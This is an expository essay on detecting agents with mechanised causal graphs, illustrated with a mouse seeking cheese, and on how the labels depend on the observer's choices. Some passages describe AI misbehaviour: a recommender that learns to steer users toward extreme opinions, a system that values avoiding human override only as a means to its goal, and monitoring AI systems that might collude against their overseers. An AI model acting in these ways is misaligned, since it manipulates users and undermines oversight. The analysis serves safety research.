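The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin after each trial to decide whether the mouse gets cheese. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to change its policy when the experimenter reverses the ice. It cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. If the right-hand square were also warm, the mouse might have kept adapting to the ice even with the coin deciding the cheese, which would have shown that it valued being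 there for its own sake.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so the first condition requires no cuts and the response survives. To test the second condition, the experimenter picks up the mouse after every choice and puts it on a random square, so the choice affects nothing. When the experimenter then moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left, the policy stays the same, provided the mouse doesn't change it for no reason. So the earlier response must have depended on what the choice would bring about.

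The second condition matters because mechanisms can respond to one another without any decision being involved. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers trained that model on past clicks, a change in how people react to content would also change the rule that produces the predictions, creating an arrow between the two mechanisms. But the predicted clicks don't affect anything further down the graph, so the rule can't be responding for the sake of such effects. The arrow therefore fails the second condition, and the method doesn't classify the predictions as a decision.

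### Labelling the variables

The terminal edges determine each variable's label. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge points out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. In the mouse's graph the only terminal edge runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable. A modeller would have drawn the same influence diagram by hand, but here nobody had to say in advance that the mouse was an agent or that it wanted cheese.

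The method then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges link them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse has one decision and one utility. Kenton and colleagues also apply the rule to a set-up that Langlois and Everitt proposed in 2021, in which a system makes two decisions in a row and a human may override either of them. The policies for both decisions respond to the same utility, so the method assigns both to a single agent. The policies also respond to the rule for overriding, since a system that ignored it would generally do worse. That response is not terminal, which means that the system cares about the chance of being overridden only because it affects whether the system reaches its goal.

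Kenton and colleagues prove that the whole procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that every agent always responds optimally.

### What the mechanism arrows add to a safety analysis

The recommender shows why drawing the mechanised graph can be useful even when the decisions are already known. One worry is that recommenders may push people towards extreme views, because this makes them easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In their influence diagram, no path from the recommendation to the predicted clicks passes through the user's later opinions, so they concluded that the recommender had no incentive to influence those opinions.

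The mechanised graph shows a gap in this argument. If the user model comes from past clicks, the way people's opinions respond to content affects the prediction rule, which in turn affects the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how content influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as a sign that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of producing the predictions, for which the conclusion would hold. But the influence diagram is the same in both cases, so the diagram alone can't show whether the design is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only when no arrows point into the mechanisms of the chance and utility variables.

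### A chain with no agent in it

Kenton and colleagues check that the method finds no agents in a system without any, using a causal chain of three variables. In the simulated world, these could be rainfall, soil moisture and plant cover. The experimenter can change how well the soil holds water or how much water the plants need, but the rain will fall as before. No mechanism responds to any other, so the method finds no terminal edges, decisions or utilities, and outputs an ordinary causal graph.

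In this chain, as in the mouse's, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, so object-level experiments could not distinguish the two chains. They also could not distinguish the mouse from a wind-up toy that always heads right. On the original floor, both reach the cheese 70% of the time, and if the experimenter lifts either onto the left-hand square, its chance of getting cheese falls to 10%. The mouse and the toy differ only when the rules change. If the cheese is mostly on the left, the mouse learns to go left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while the toy keeps going right and succeeds 30% of the time.

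Much of the causal test's improvement over the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices comes from the extra data. The Bayesian comparison gave even odds for a mouse that always went right. If an analyst gave it the record of the whole experiment, including the move of the cheese, the odds would heavily favour "agent", because the goal of getting cheese would explain the switch from right to left and a fixed tendency to go right would not. The causal test adds a guide to which experiments to run. It also lets the analyst look for the goal among the measured variables instead of listing possible goals beforehand.

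### A mouse that can see the cheese

Adapting a policy is different from changing an action. Take the mouse that sees the cheese and always steps towards it. When the experimenter moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left, the mouse goes left more often, but its policy is still "step towards the cheese". The method would correctly draw no arrow from how the cheese is placed to the policy, because a mouse that can see the cheese doesn't need to know how often it is on each side.

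Koller and Milch call one decision *strategically relevant* to another if, to choose well, the person making the second has to consider the policy used for the first. Kenton and colleagues use a broader version that also covers chance and utility variables. A test on the graph shows which mechanisms are relevant to a given decision. The ice is relevant to the sighted mouse's decision, but the frequency of cheese on each side is not.

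An experimenter should therefore change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its step. The best policy is then to step away from the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese should eventually learn to do this, whereas one that just steps towards any cheese it sees will keep sliding away from it.

Kenton and colleagues can also use the graph test in reverse, starting with a proposed influence diagram and deriving the mechanism arrows that should exist if the diagram is right. Researchers can then look for those arrows by experiment. If a component labelled as a decision doesn't respond to any of the changes it should, either the label is wrong or the experiment failed to make the component aware of them.

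### The firm and the rock

Kenton and colleagues introduce their definition by contrasting a firm that sets prices with the rock that happens to fit a pipe. Suppose the firm sells $100 - P$ items a day at a price of $P$ pounds, and the items cost nothing to make. Its best price is £50, which earns £2,500 a day. If customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that sales fall to $100 - 2P$, nobody will buy at £50, and the best price is £25, which earns £1,250 a day. A firm that learns of this change will cut its price. Its pricing rule therefore depends on how sales vary with price, but it would no longer do so if a subsidy guaranteed the firm the same profit however much it sold. So the price is a decision, profit is what the firm values, and sales are a means to profit.

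The rock, by contrast, stays the same size when the experimenter widens the pipe. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something, and any other system that influences it does so incidentally.

The test can also distinguish the plumber's rock from the one that rolled into place by chance, if the experimenter announces the wider pipe before the plumber chooses. Once the plumber has put the rock in the pipe and left, both rocks will fail the test.

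If the programmer rewires the hut's heater to cool the hut, the existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the hut is cold, making the hut even colder. By this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They make the same distinction between a trained network whose policy is frozen and the training process that produced it. Including the creation process locates the goal-directedness sensibly, because the thermostat keeps the hut warm as a result of somebody wanting a warm hut and knowing how the heater worked. It may still seem like a convenient way to rescue the definition.

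### How fast and how well a system adapts

The algorithm gives a yes or no for each arrow, but real systems adapt to different extents. MacDermott and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the extent. One compares how well the system does after the change with how well it could have done. After the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that goes left 80% of the time gets the cheese with probability 0.62. The best possible probability is 0.70, so the mouse falls short by 0.08, while the wind-up toy falls short by 0.40. Other measures cover the range of environmental changes a system can cope with and the range of new goals someone could redirect it to.

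The speed at which a system adapts also affects the yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a classification from Dennett, who distinguished creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, but a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. An experimenter who cooled the simulated world for a hundred time steps might find no change in the grazing animal's behaviour, even though its descendants would have adapted over the full ten thousand.

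## When the causal test is guaranteed to be right

An analyst who uses the causal test needs to know when to believe the diagram it produces. Kenton and colleagues provide a theorem about this. If the system really is a game that meets five assumptions, and the analyst knows how it behaves under every intervention, the procedure returns exactly the right diagram. It finds every arrow, decision and utility, assigns the decisions and utilities to the right agents, and adds nothing false. The assumptions are:

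1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's group. A decision connects to one of the same agent's utilities if it can affect that utility without going through another of the agent's utilities.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the best policy for every situation it could face.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same order of preference.
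4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The abstract of the 2022 paper described an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adds the qualification that it works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

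### How the proof uses the assumptions

The proof first shows that the procedure finds every real decision. By the first assumption, there is a route from the mouse's choice to something it values, here through its position. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter remove all chance from that route, so that the ice always takes the mouse where it chose to go and the cheese is always on the right. The best policy is now to go right, and by the second assumption the mouse adopts it. When the experimenter moves the cheese permanently to the left, the mouse switches to going left.

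The third assumption is needed for the test in which the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square regardless of what it chooses. Every policy is then equally good, so a mouse that broke ties at random might switch policies when the cheese moved. It would seem to respond to the cheese even when its choice had no effects, and the procedure would wrongly conclude that the choice was not a decision. In a larger game, the experimenter makes each variable on the route copy the one before it and makes all other variables ignore the decision.

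The proof must also show that only real utilities get that label. The mouse stopped responding to the ice once its own position no longer affected whether it got cheese, and the same argument applies to any variable that is not a utility.

The terminal edges therefore match the connections between decisions and utilities, and the first assumption ensures that each connected group is one agent. Without that assumption, the procedure could miscount the agents. For example, if one person owns a bakery and a garage, and the prices in one never affect the profits of the other, no experiment on those variables can show whether there is one owner or two. The assumption also rules out separate agents who share a utility.

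Finally, the proof has to show that the test labels only decisions as decisions. This takes almost no argument, because the fourth assumption is nearly the same claim. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that this pattern of adaptation is a sign of agency, and shows that the experiments will find the pattern.

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that people would have had different reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions, so he attributed the decision to evolution. An analyst who does not think of evolution as an agent would call the same label a false positive, and further experiments would not settle the disagreement.

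### Finding every decision, with some false alarms

Few real systems meet all five assumptions. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision:

- The variable set includes one of the agent's utilities, or something on the route from the decision to a utility.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to affect its policy.
- The experimenter can make a change that alters the best policy for controlling the variable.
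- The experimenter makes the change in a way that lets the agent's policy respond.

These conditions do not require perfect choices or complete control over the world. The test would still detect the decision of a mouse that goes left only 80% of the time after the cheese moves. However, the procedure may label some variables as decisions when they are not. For someone checking whether a software system contains an agent nobody intended to build, such false alarms could be preferable to missing an agent, because they can investigate a false alarm but would not know to look for an agent the test missed.

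Imperfect agents do require larger changes. Hammond and colleagues' framework can represent an agent that accepts any policy close enough to the best one. Suppose the mouse accepts any policy whose chance of success is within 0.15 of the best. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 60% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.45 and going left with probability 0.55, so the mouse can keep going right. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so the mouse has to go left on at least 62.5% of trials.

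It is also hard for an agent to choose well in every situation, because some situations may never arise. If the experimenter always puts the cheese on the right, a mouse that can see the cheese never practises with cheese on the left, and it loses nothing by having a bad rule for that case. Its policy may therefore depend on how often the cheese is on each side, even though a mouse that chose well in every situation would not need that information.

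Hammond and colleagues find the same difference in their job-market game. The share of lazy workers is irrelevant to workers' policy if they must choose well whatever their temperament, but relevant if they only have to maximise their average utility, because any plan for lazy workers is then good enough when there are none. Trained systems also learn mostly from situations they have met, so an experimenter could easily find arrows that the theorem's idealised agents would not produce.

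### An agent that cannot directly affect its own goal

Kenton and colleagues describe a two-agent game that violates the first assumption. The first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both utilities.

Suppose a bookshop and a café each decide whether to open on Sundays. The café makes £100 if both open, loses £50 if it opens alone, and makes nothing if it stays closed. The bookshop's owner does not care about Sunday sales, but she wants a coffee and can get one only if the café is open. Neither knows what the other will do on a particular Sunday, but the café learns what the bookshop usually does.

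If the experimenter changes the café's profits so that opening pays only when the bookshop is closed, the café changes its policy. The procedure therefore correctly identifies the café's opening as a decision and its profit as a utility.

To test the bookshop, the experimenter changes the rule for coffee, perhaps by adding a street stall that sells coffee only when the café is closed. During this test, leave-one-out discovery holds the café's policy fixed. The bookshop's opening then has no effect on whether its owner gets coffee, so she has no reason to change her habit. The procedure therefore finds no arrow from the coffee rule to the bookshop's policy, and it labels both the bookshop's opening and the owner's coffee as chance variables. If the café had no stake in its own opening either, the procedure would find no agents.

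Yet the owner has a reason to open on Sundays. If she does so regularly, the café will learn to open too, and she will get her coffee. Her policy affects her utility by changing the café's policy, even though her decision on any single Sunday can't do so. The theorem's assumptions exclude agents who influence their utility this way.

Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised graph is correct in this case and the mistake comes from converting it into an influence diagram. An analyst who keeps the mechanised graph can still trace the route from the bookshop's policy to the café's policy, and from there to the café's opening and the coffee. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to make the conversion handle such cases.

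### Agents that choose a policy for its effects

Decision theorists have long studied agents that would use a route like the bookshop owner's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents several such agents with the same kind of graph. One of its examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box or both the closed box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

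A person who considers only the effects of their action will take both boxes, because the closed box's contents cannot change now and the other box adds $1,000. This amounts to choosing the action $d$ with the highest value of $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=d)]$, where "do" marks an intervention. A person who considers the effects of their policy instead chooses the policy $\tilde d$ with the highest value of $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$. The predictor responds to the policy, so the expected winnings are

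$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99\times \$1{,}000{,}000=\$990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99\times \$1{,}000+0.01\times \$1{,}001{,}000=\$11{,}000$$

The bookshop owner is in a similar position, because the café responds to her policy as the predictor does. The 2023 paper covers only problems with a single decision, so it does not repair the procedure for two agents. But it describes a relevant experiment, which assigns policies at random to many similar agents and records how well each one does. With bookshops, this experiment would show that opening on Sundays gets the owner coffee, but not that she opens for that reason. To test her reason, an experimenter could announce that the café will no longer respond to the bookshop's habits and check whether she stops opening. Leave-one-out discovery does not make this comparison, because it fixes the café's policy throughout.

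MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli also give a safety reason for studying these agents. Some proposals for controlling AI have several systems police one another, in the hope that each will do best by not cooperating with the rest. Systems that choose policies for their effects on other systems' policies might still collude against the people overseeing them.

### A correct diagram that hides an influence

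The procedure can label every variable correctly and still produce an influence diagram that leaves out something important. This happens with the recommender whose click model is based on past users.

Suppose users with moderate opinions click on 30% of calm videos. They click on 20% of angry videos if their opinions stay moderate, but on 50% if the videos make their opinions more extreme. If angry videos had this effect on two-thirds of past users who started out moderate, the click model learns a rate of 40% for angry videos:

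$$\tfrac23\times 0.5+\tfrac13\times 0.2=0.4$$

The recommender therefore shows angry videos to new users with moderate opinions. If nobody's opinions had changed, the learned rate would have been 20%, and the recommender would have shown calm videos. Its policy depends on how videos change people's opinions, although it receives no reward for changing them.

The procedure correctly labels the recommendation as a decision, the predicted clicks as a utility and the user's later opinion as a chance variable. It draws no direct arrow from the way opinions change to the recommender's policy, because the policy doesn't respond while the experimenter holds the click model fixed. The influence appears only as an arrow from the way opinions change to the click model's rule and another from that rule to the policy. Both arrows disappear in the conversion to an influence diagram, because an influence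 diagram contains no mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, under the same five assumptions, an analyst can reconstruct the mechanised graph from the influence diagram despite this loss if every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. The click model does not meet this condition, because the only arrow into its rule is not terminal. An analyst working from the diagram would recover the arrow from the click model's rule to the policy, but not the one from people's opinions to that rule.

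### The number of experiments

The correctness theorem starts from complete knowledge of how the system responds to interventions, and acquiring this knowledge can be expensive. With $k$ variables, leave-one-out discovery considers $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs. If each variable has two settings, each pair may need a comparison under every setting of the other $k-2$ variables, so the maximum number of comparisons is

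$$k(k-1)\times 2^{k-2}$$

The mouse's world has six variables, including the mechanisms. If each had only two settings, there would be up to 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. Many of these use the same data, so the experimenter would need to run 6 × 2⁵ = 192 different conditions. (The earlier total of 640 was higher because it allowed four possible rules for the ice and four for the cheese.)

In a comment on the forum post, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered the question in great detail. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the running time does so only if a fixed number of background settings is enough for each pair, which is not generally true. For example, when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so an experimenter who varied the ice only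 in that setting would miss the arrow. The procedure can stop testing a pair once it finds a difference, but it has to try every background setting before ruling out an arrow.

Chance variation makes this harder. Suppose the experimenter counts a difference as real if it passes a 5% significance test. With 16 separate comparisons for a pair that has no real connection, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{16}$, or about 56%, and one false alarm is enough for the experimenter to draw an arrow. A stricter test would reduce false alarms, but the experimenter would need more trials in each condition to detect real effects.

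Kenton and colleagues cite faster algorithms that could replace leave-one-out. For the object-level variables, they cite Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) on graphs without loops. For the mechanisms, which can affect one another in loops, they cite Forré and Mooij (2018).

Loops can also violate Kenton and colleagues' assumption that the system settles into a unique outcome after every intervention, because games often have several. Hammond and colleagues' job-market game has three kinds of equilibrium, in which the average worker's utility is 5, 4 or 3.5. Leave-one-out mostly avoids this problem by letting only one mechanism respond at a time. An algorithm that let several agents adapt together might get different results depending on which equilibrium they reached.

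Kenton also suggested coarse-graining, which means replacing many variables with fewer summary ones. He expected this to usually preserve whether a system contains any agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities. He had no results to support this at the time.

Everitt considered the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" because he saw the work's main value as clarifying concepts. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to think through a design. An engineer who already understands the recommender well enough can work out how its policy would respond to a change in users without running hundreds of experiments, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar system has to run them.

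### Letting the system learn about a change

The experimenter needs definite ways to change and to measure each mechanism. Everitt suggested that repeated interactions provide both, and that they also naturally separate mechanisms, which stay the same from trial to trial, from object-level variables, which can differ.

This works well for a mouse or a program that an experimenter can run many times. It is less useful for a system that acts only once, or one that notices a change and adapts within a single trial. Carey also pointed out that an action cannot affect the policy that produced it, so the policy can respond only to something that represents the action's likely effects. When an ant fights, it is unclear whether anything in it represents saving the queen, or how accurate its expectations about the fight would have to be. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers,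 and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

When only some of a system's agents learn of a change, an analyst can represent the experiment with four basic operations from *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*: changing how an object-level variable depends on its causes, changing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. The paper proves that combinations of these operations cover every possible causal intervention. Suppose an experimenter tells only the café about a street festival that will bring it customers every Sunday. The analyst can hold the bookshop's policy at its old value, add the festival, and let the café respond. These operations help an experimenter record what each agent knew, but the theory applies to games whose decisions and utilities are already labelled, so it does not extend the correctness theorem to unlabelled variables.

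### Whether passive records could be enough

Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when an analyst could discover agents from observational data. They mention related rules, published by Correa and Bareinboim in 2020, for working out the effects of changed mechanisms from such data.

The mouse and the wind-up toy behave identically until something changes the rules of their world, so a record without such changes can't distinguish them. But some records contain natural experiments. Suppose the floor becomes so slippery every winter that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the mouse reverses its choices a few weeks after each freeze. That would be good evidence that its policy responds to the ice, unless the cold affected its choices in some other way. But it would not show what the mouse valued. To learn that, the analyst would need periods when the mouse's position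 had no effect on whether it got cheese and others when its choice had no effect on anything, and few records are likely to contain both.

Comparing many similar systems might provide more evidence, because an agent's policy tends to vary with the mechanisms that affect which policy is best. An analyst with records from hundreds of simulated worlds could search for mechanisms that vary together and treat them as possible signs of an agent. However, this would produce false alarms, because the recommender's click model varies with people's behaviour even though it is not a decision.

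## How far the answer depends on the observer's choices

The theorem behind the causal test assumes that the set of variables has already been chosen, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects the result. If an analyst leaves out something the agent values but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. It likewise labels the direct effects of a decision as decisions if the analyst includes them but leaves out the decision itself.

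### The thermometer and the mouse

In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a workshop builds it. An analyst records three variables: the blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. The analyst finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently, or if people measured temperature on another scale. The procedure labels the blueprint a decision, the correctness of the reading a utility, and the thermometer a chance variable.

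A second analyst leaves out the blueprint. When the scale changes, the workshop makes a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a decision. The two analysts don't contradict each other, because they mean different things by "the rule that produces the thermometer". The first means how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, which stays the same when the scale changes, while the second means which instruments get made, which changes with the scale.

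A third analyst records the blueprint and the thermometer but not the reading. The designer now seems to adapt the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a utility. The thermometer has received all three labels, although nothing in the workshop changed.

Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable. A label can also mislead, as it does for the mouse on the ice if an experimenter records the mouse's choice and position but not whether it gets the cheese. When the experimenter makes the ice carry the mouse the wrong way, the mouse changes its policy. The graph contains no variable downstream of the mouse's position, so the experimenter has no further link to cut, and the procedure labels the position a utility. The mouse therefore appears to want to be on the right, but this apparent goal will switch to the left if someone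 moves the cheese there.

Adding another variable can make this worse. Suppose the experimenter also records where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse gets it. The mouse adapts when the cheese is usually on the other side, but stops adapting when its choice has no effect on where it ends up. Under the procedure's rules, the cheese's location is therefore a utility too. Yet the mouse can't move the cheese, and doesn't care which side the cheese is on as long as the mouse ends up there. It is safer to read the label as "this matters to the agent, and I measured nothing further down the causal chain" than as "the agent wants this".

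### The choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general also depends on the observer's choices. In their account, an agent has four properties (a boundary, being the source of its own actions, goals and adaptation). They say an observer has to make a separate choice before checking for each property, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

For boundaries, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For the source of an action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The wall's movement seems to start with the ball and its operator, but an observer needs a set of causal variables to say where an action starts, and Kenton and colleagues' results depend on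 that set.

The observer also needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because any system can be described as having some goal. A rock, for example, could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer's criterion. The mouse that can see the cheese adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its policy has to change.

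Abel and colleagues conclude that agency can only be measured relative to a frame, and that a basic science of agency must account for this. They describe their argument as philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of the main claim to future work.

Some of the four choices seem more damaging to the idea of detecting agents than others. An observer who asks about the person and one who asks about the person with the stick are asking about different things, so both can be right. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The disagreement about the sighted mouse is largely about the meaning of "adapt", and it disappears once both observers agree to ask whether the mouse's policy changes. Disagreements about goals are harder to resolve, because two observers can agree on the boundary, the question and every measurement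 and still attribute different goals.

Abel and colleagues also claim that one plausible set of causal variables can reveal an agent where another plausible set reveals none. A poor set can hide an agent. If the experimenter records only the mouse's choice and the day's rainfall, the procedure finds no agent because the choice affects nothing else in the data. But this looks more like missing data than a rival point of view. In the thermometer example, all three analysts find an agent and disagree only about which variables are its decision and its goal. Kenton and colleagues say, however, that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds agents.

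### Many goals and beliefs for one behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its sequel make the problem of goals precise. They describe a theorist who knows the probability of each response a system could give to every possible sequence of inputs. That is more than any table could provide, so the ambiguity they report doesn't come from a shortage of data.

To interpret the system, the theorist invents an environment for it, which the papers call a *teleo-environment*. This environment receives the system's actions and produces what the system senses, along with a success signal that the system can't see. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once, the theorist may treat the system as if it believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. The invented environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

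Suppose a mouse always chooses right. Several interpretations fit:

| What the mouse supposedly believes | What it supposedly wants | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice takes it where it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time | To get the cheese | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The ice takes it the wrong way 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the left 90% of the time | To get the cheese | 0.70 | 0.30 |
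| The ice takes it where it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the left 90% of the time | To avoid the cheese | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Going left ruins everything | To go on having a chance | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing it does makes any difference | Something it will get anyway | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows show how beliefs and goals can compensate for each other. The last row is trivial, and an interpretation like it fits every system.

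As the fourth row shows, any deterministic behaviour can be the only optimal one, because the theorist can invent an environment in which the slightest departure from it makes success impossible. The papers also prove that a system that behaves randomly is never the only optimal one, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. So a system can be specified exactly by some goal and set of beliefs if and only if it is deterministic, whether or not anyone would call it an agent.

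Another of the theorems shows that, for systems with no limits on memory or other resources, an observer cannot eliminate interpretations by watching whether the system's supposed beliefs change sensibly as it receives evidence. If a system's behaviour is optimal for an invented environment, it remains optimal after the theorist updates that environment using Bayes' rule.

Unusually, the update also requires the theorist to assume that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once, and its first move succeeds nine times in ten, but it can't tell whether the move worked. For its second move, button A succeeds only if the first move did, and button B succeeds only if the first move failed. The system should press B, and it will look as if it is certain that its first move failed.

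These results explain the doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* about telling agents from non-agents. Orseau and colleagues' comparison starts from well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. But if every deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, then being optimal for something can't distinguish agents from everything else.

The theorem is a decisive objection to defining an agent as anything that is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, but it doesn't rule out other definitions. Kenton and colleagues' definition still separates the mouse from the wind-up toy, although both are optimal in some invented environment. Anyone who uses that definition has to defend it on other grounds.

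The first paper also acknowledges that its framework cannot rank interpretations. It suggests that saying a system believes it must act exactly as it does is rarely useful, and that a better account might come from studying systems with limited resources, for which the theorem about updating doesn't always hold.

### Wanting the cheese or failing to avoid it

The obvious way to rank interpretations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is not enough. They consider an observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ and surroundings perfectly, and wants to know what the person values. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour:

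$$p(R)=\pi$$

Without further assumptions, an observer can't narrow down the reward from the policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. An AI system that tries to serve the person could do very badly if it guesses the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is a reward it can't rule out on which its shortfall is at least half of the largest possible.

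They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Three degenerate pairs are easy to build from the policy itself:

- a planner that always follows $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1.

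In any correct pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

Reversing a sensible pair creates another problem. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

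$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

An observer can describe the mouse as wanting the cheese and choosing well, or as wanting to avoid the cheese and always making the worst available choice. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, though how short is a matter of judgement. The proof doesn't establish which of the two pairs is shorter, and a difference of a few bits could still matter, since ten bits would give prior odds of 1,024 to 1. More data can't change the odds, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

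They also conjecture that the pair people would consider right is substantially more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a good reason to expect the right pair to be complicated, but a weaker reason to expect it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs, which have to reproduce the same quirks. The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

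The labels in Kenton and colleagues' diagram are the same whether the mouse is good at getting the cheese or bad at avoiding it. In both cases, its policy responds to the cheese for its own sake and to the ice only as a means. The diagram represents the mouse as wanting more cheese rather than less because the procedure assumes that agents choose the best policy.

### What experiments can settle

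Experiments can still rule out many interpretations that fit a passive record. Suppose the mouse in the table above learns of every change. On the second row, it would learn how the ice really works. On the third row, where it wants to avoid the cheese, it would go left once it learned that the cheese was usually on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse starts going left, the fourth row fails too, because going left was supposed to ruin everything.

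Amin and Singh (2016), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, proved that an observer can identify the reward of an agent that always chooses optimally by watching it under every possible set of rules for how actions affect the world. The only uncertainty left is about changes of scale that don't affect the agent's preferences. Kenton and colleagues proved a similar result. If two analysts agree on the variables and the theorem's five assumptions hold, complete experiments leave only one correct diagram.

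Both results assume that the agent chooses well, and Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens without that assumption. A mouse that wanted to avoid the cheese but always chose the worst action for that goal would switch sides at the same times as a mouse that wanted the cheese. A theorist could also replace the fourth row with a longer one, in which the mouse must go right before the cheese moves and left afterwards.

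To infer preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding a few "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and how rational they are, then inferring the rest from data. One such assumption is that the mouse is reasonably competent. It seems sensible, but the observer has to supply it because it can't be inferred from the experiment's results.

### Whether relative means arbitrary

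Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary, but they suggest that observers could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If that works, the choices are relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed, for example, depends on whether someone measures it from the platform or from another train, but a simple rule converts one measurement into the other.

The causal test has part of a conversion rule. When an analyst leaves a decision variable out of the diagram, the decision label moves to its effects, and when they leave out a utility variable, the utility label moves to its causes. The three analysts of the thermometer could use this rule to work out why their diagrams differ. Kenton and colleagues state and illustrate the rule but don't prove a general theorem about it. Abel and colleagues don't provide a conversion rule for any of their four choices.

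Some frames predict better than others. If somebody moves the cheese, an experimenter who has never measured its position will expect the mouse to keep heading right, while one who has measured it will expect the mouse to switch, and anyone can check which prediction was correct. Orseau and colleagues' likelihoods measure this kind of advantage, although they depend on the prior and on which explanations the analyst includes. These particular cases don't prove that one frame will always predict better, and predictive accuracy can't decide between the two members of a reversed pair, because their predictions are identical.

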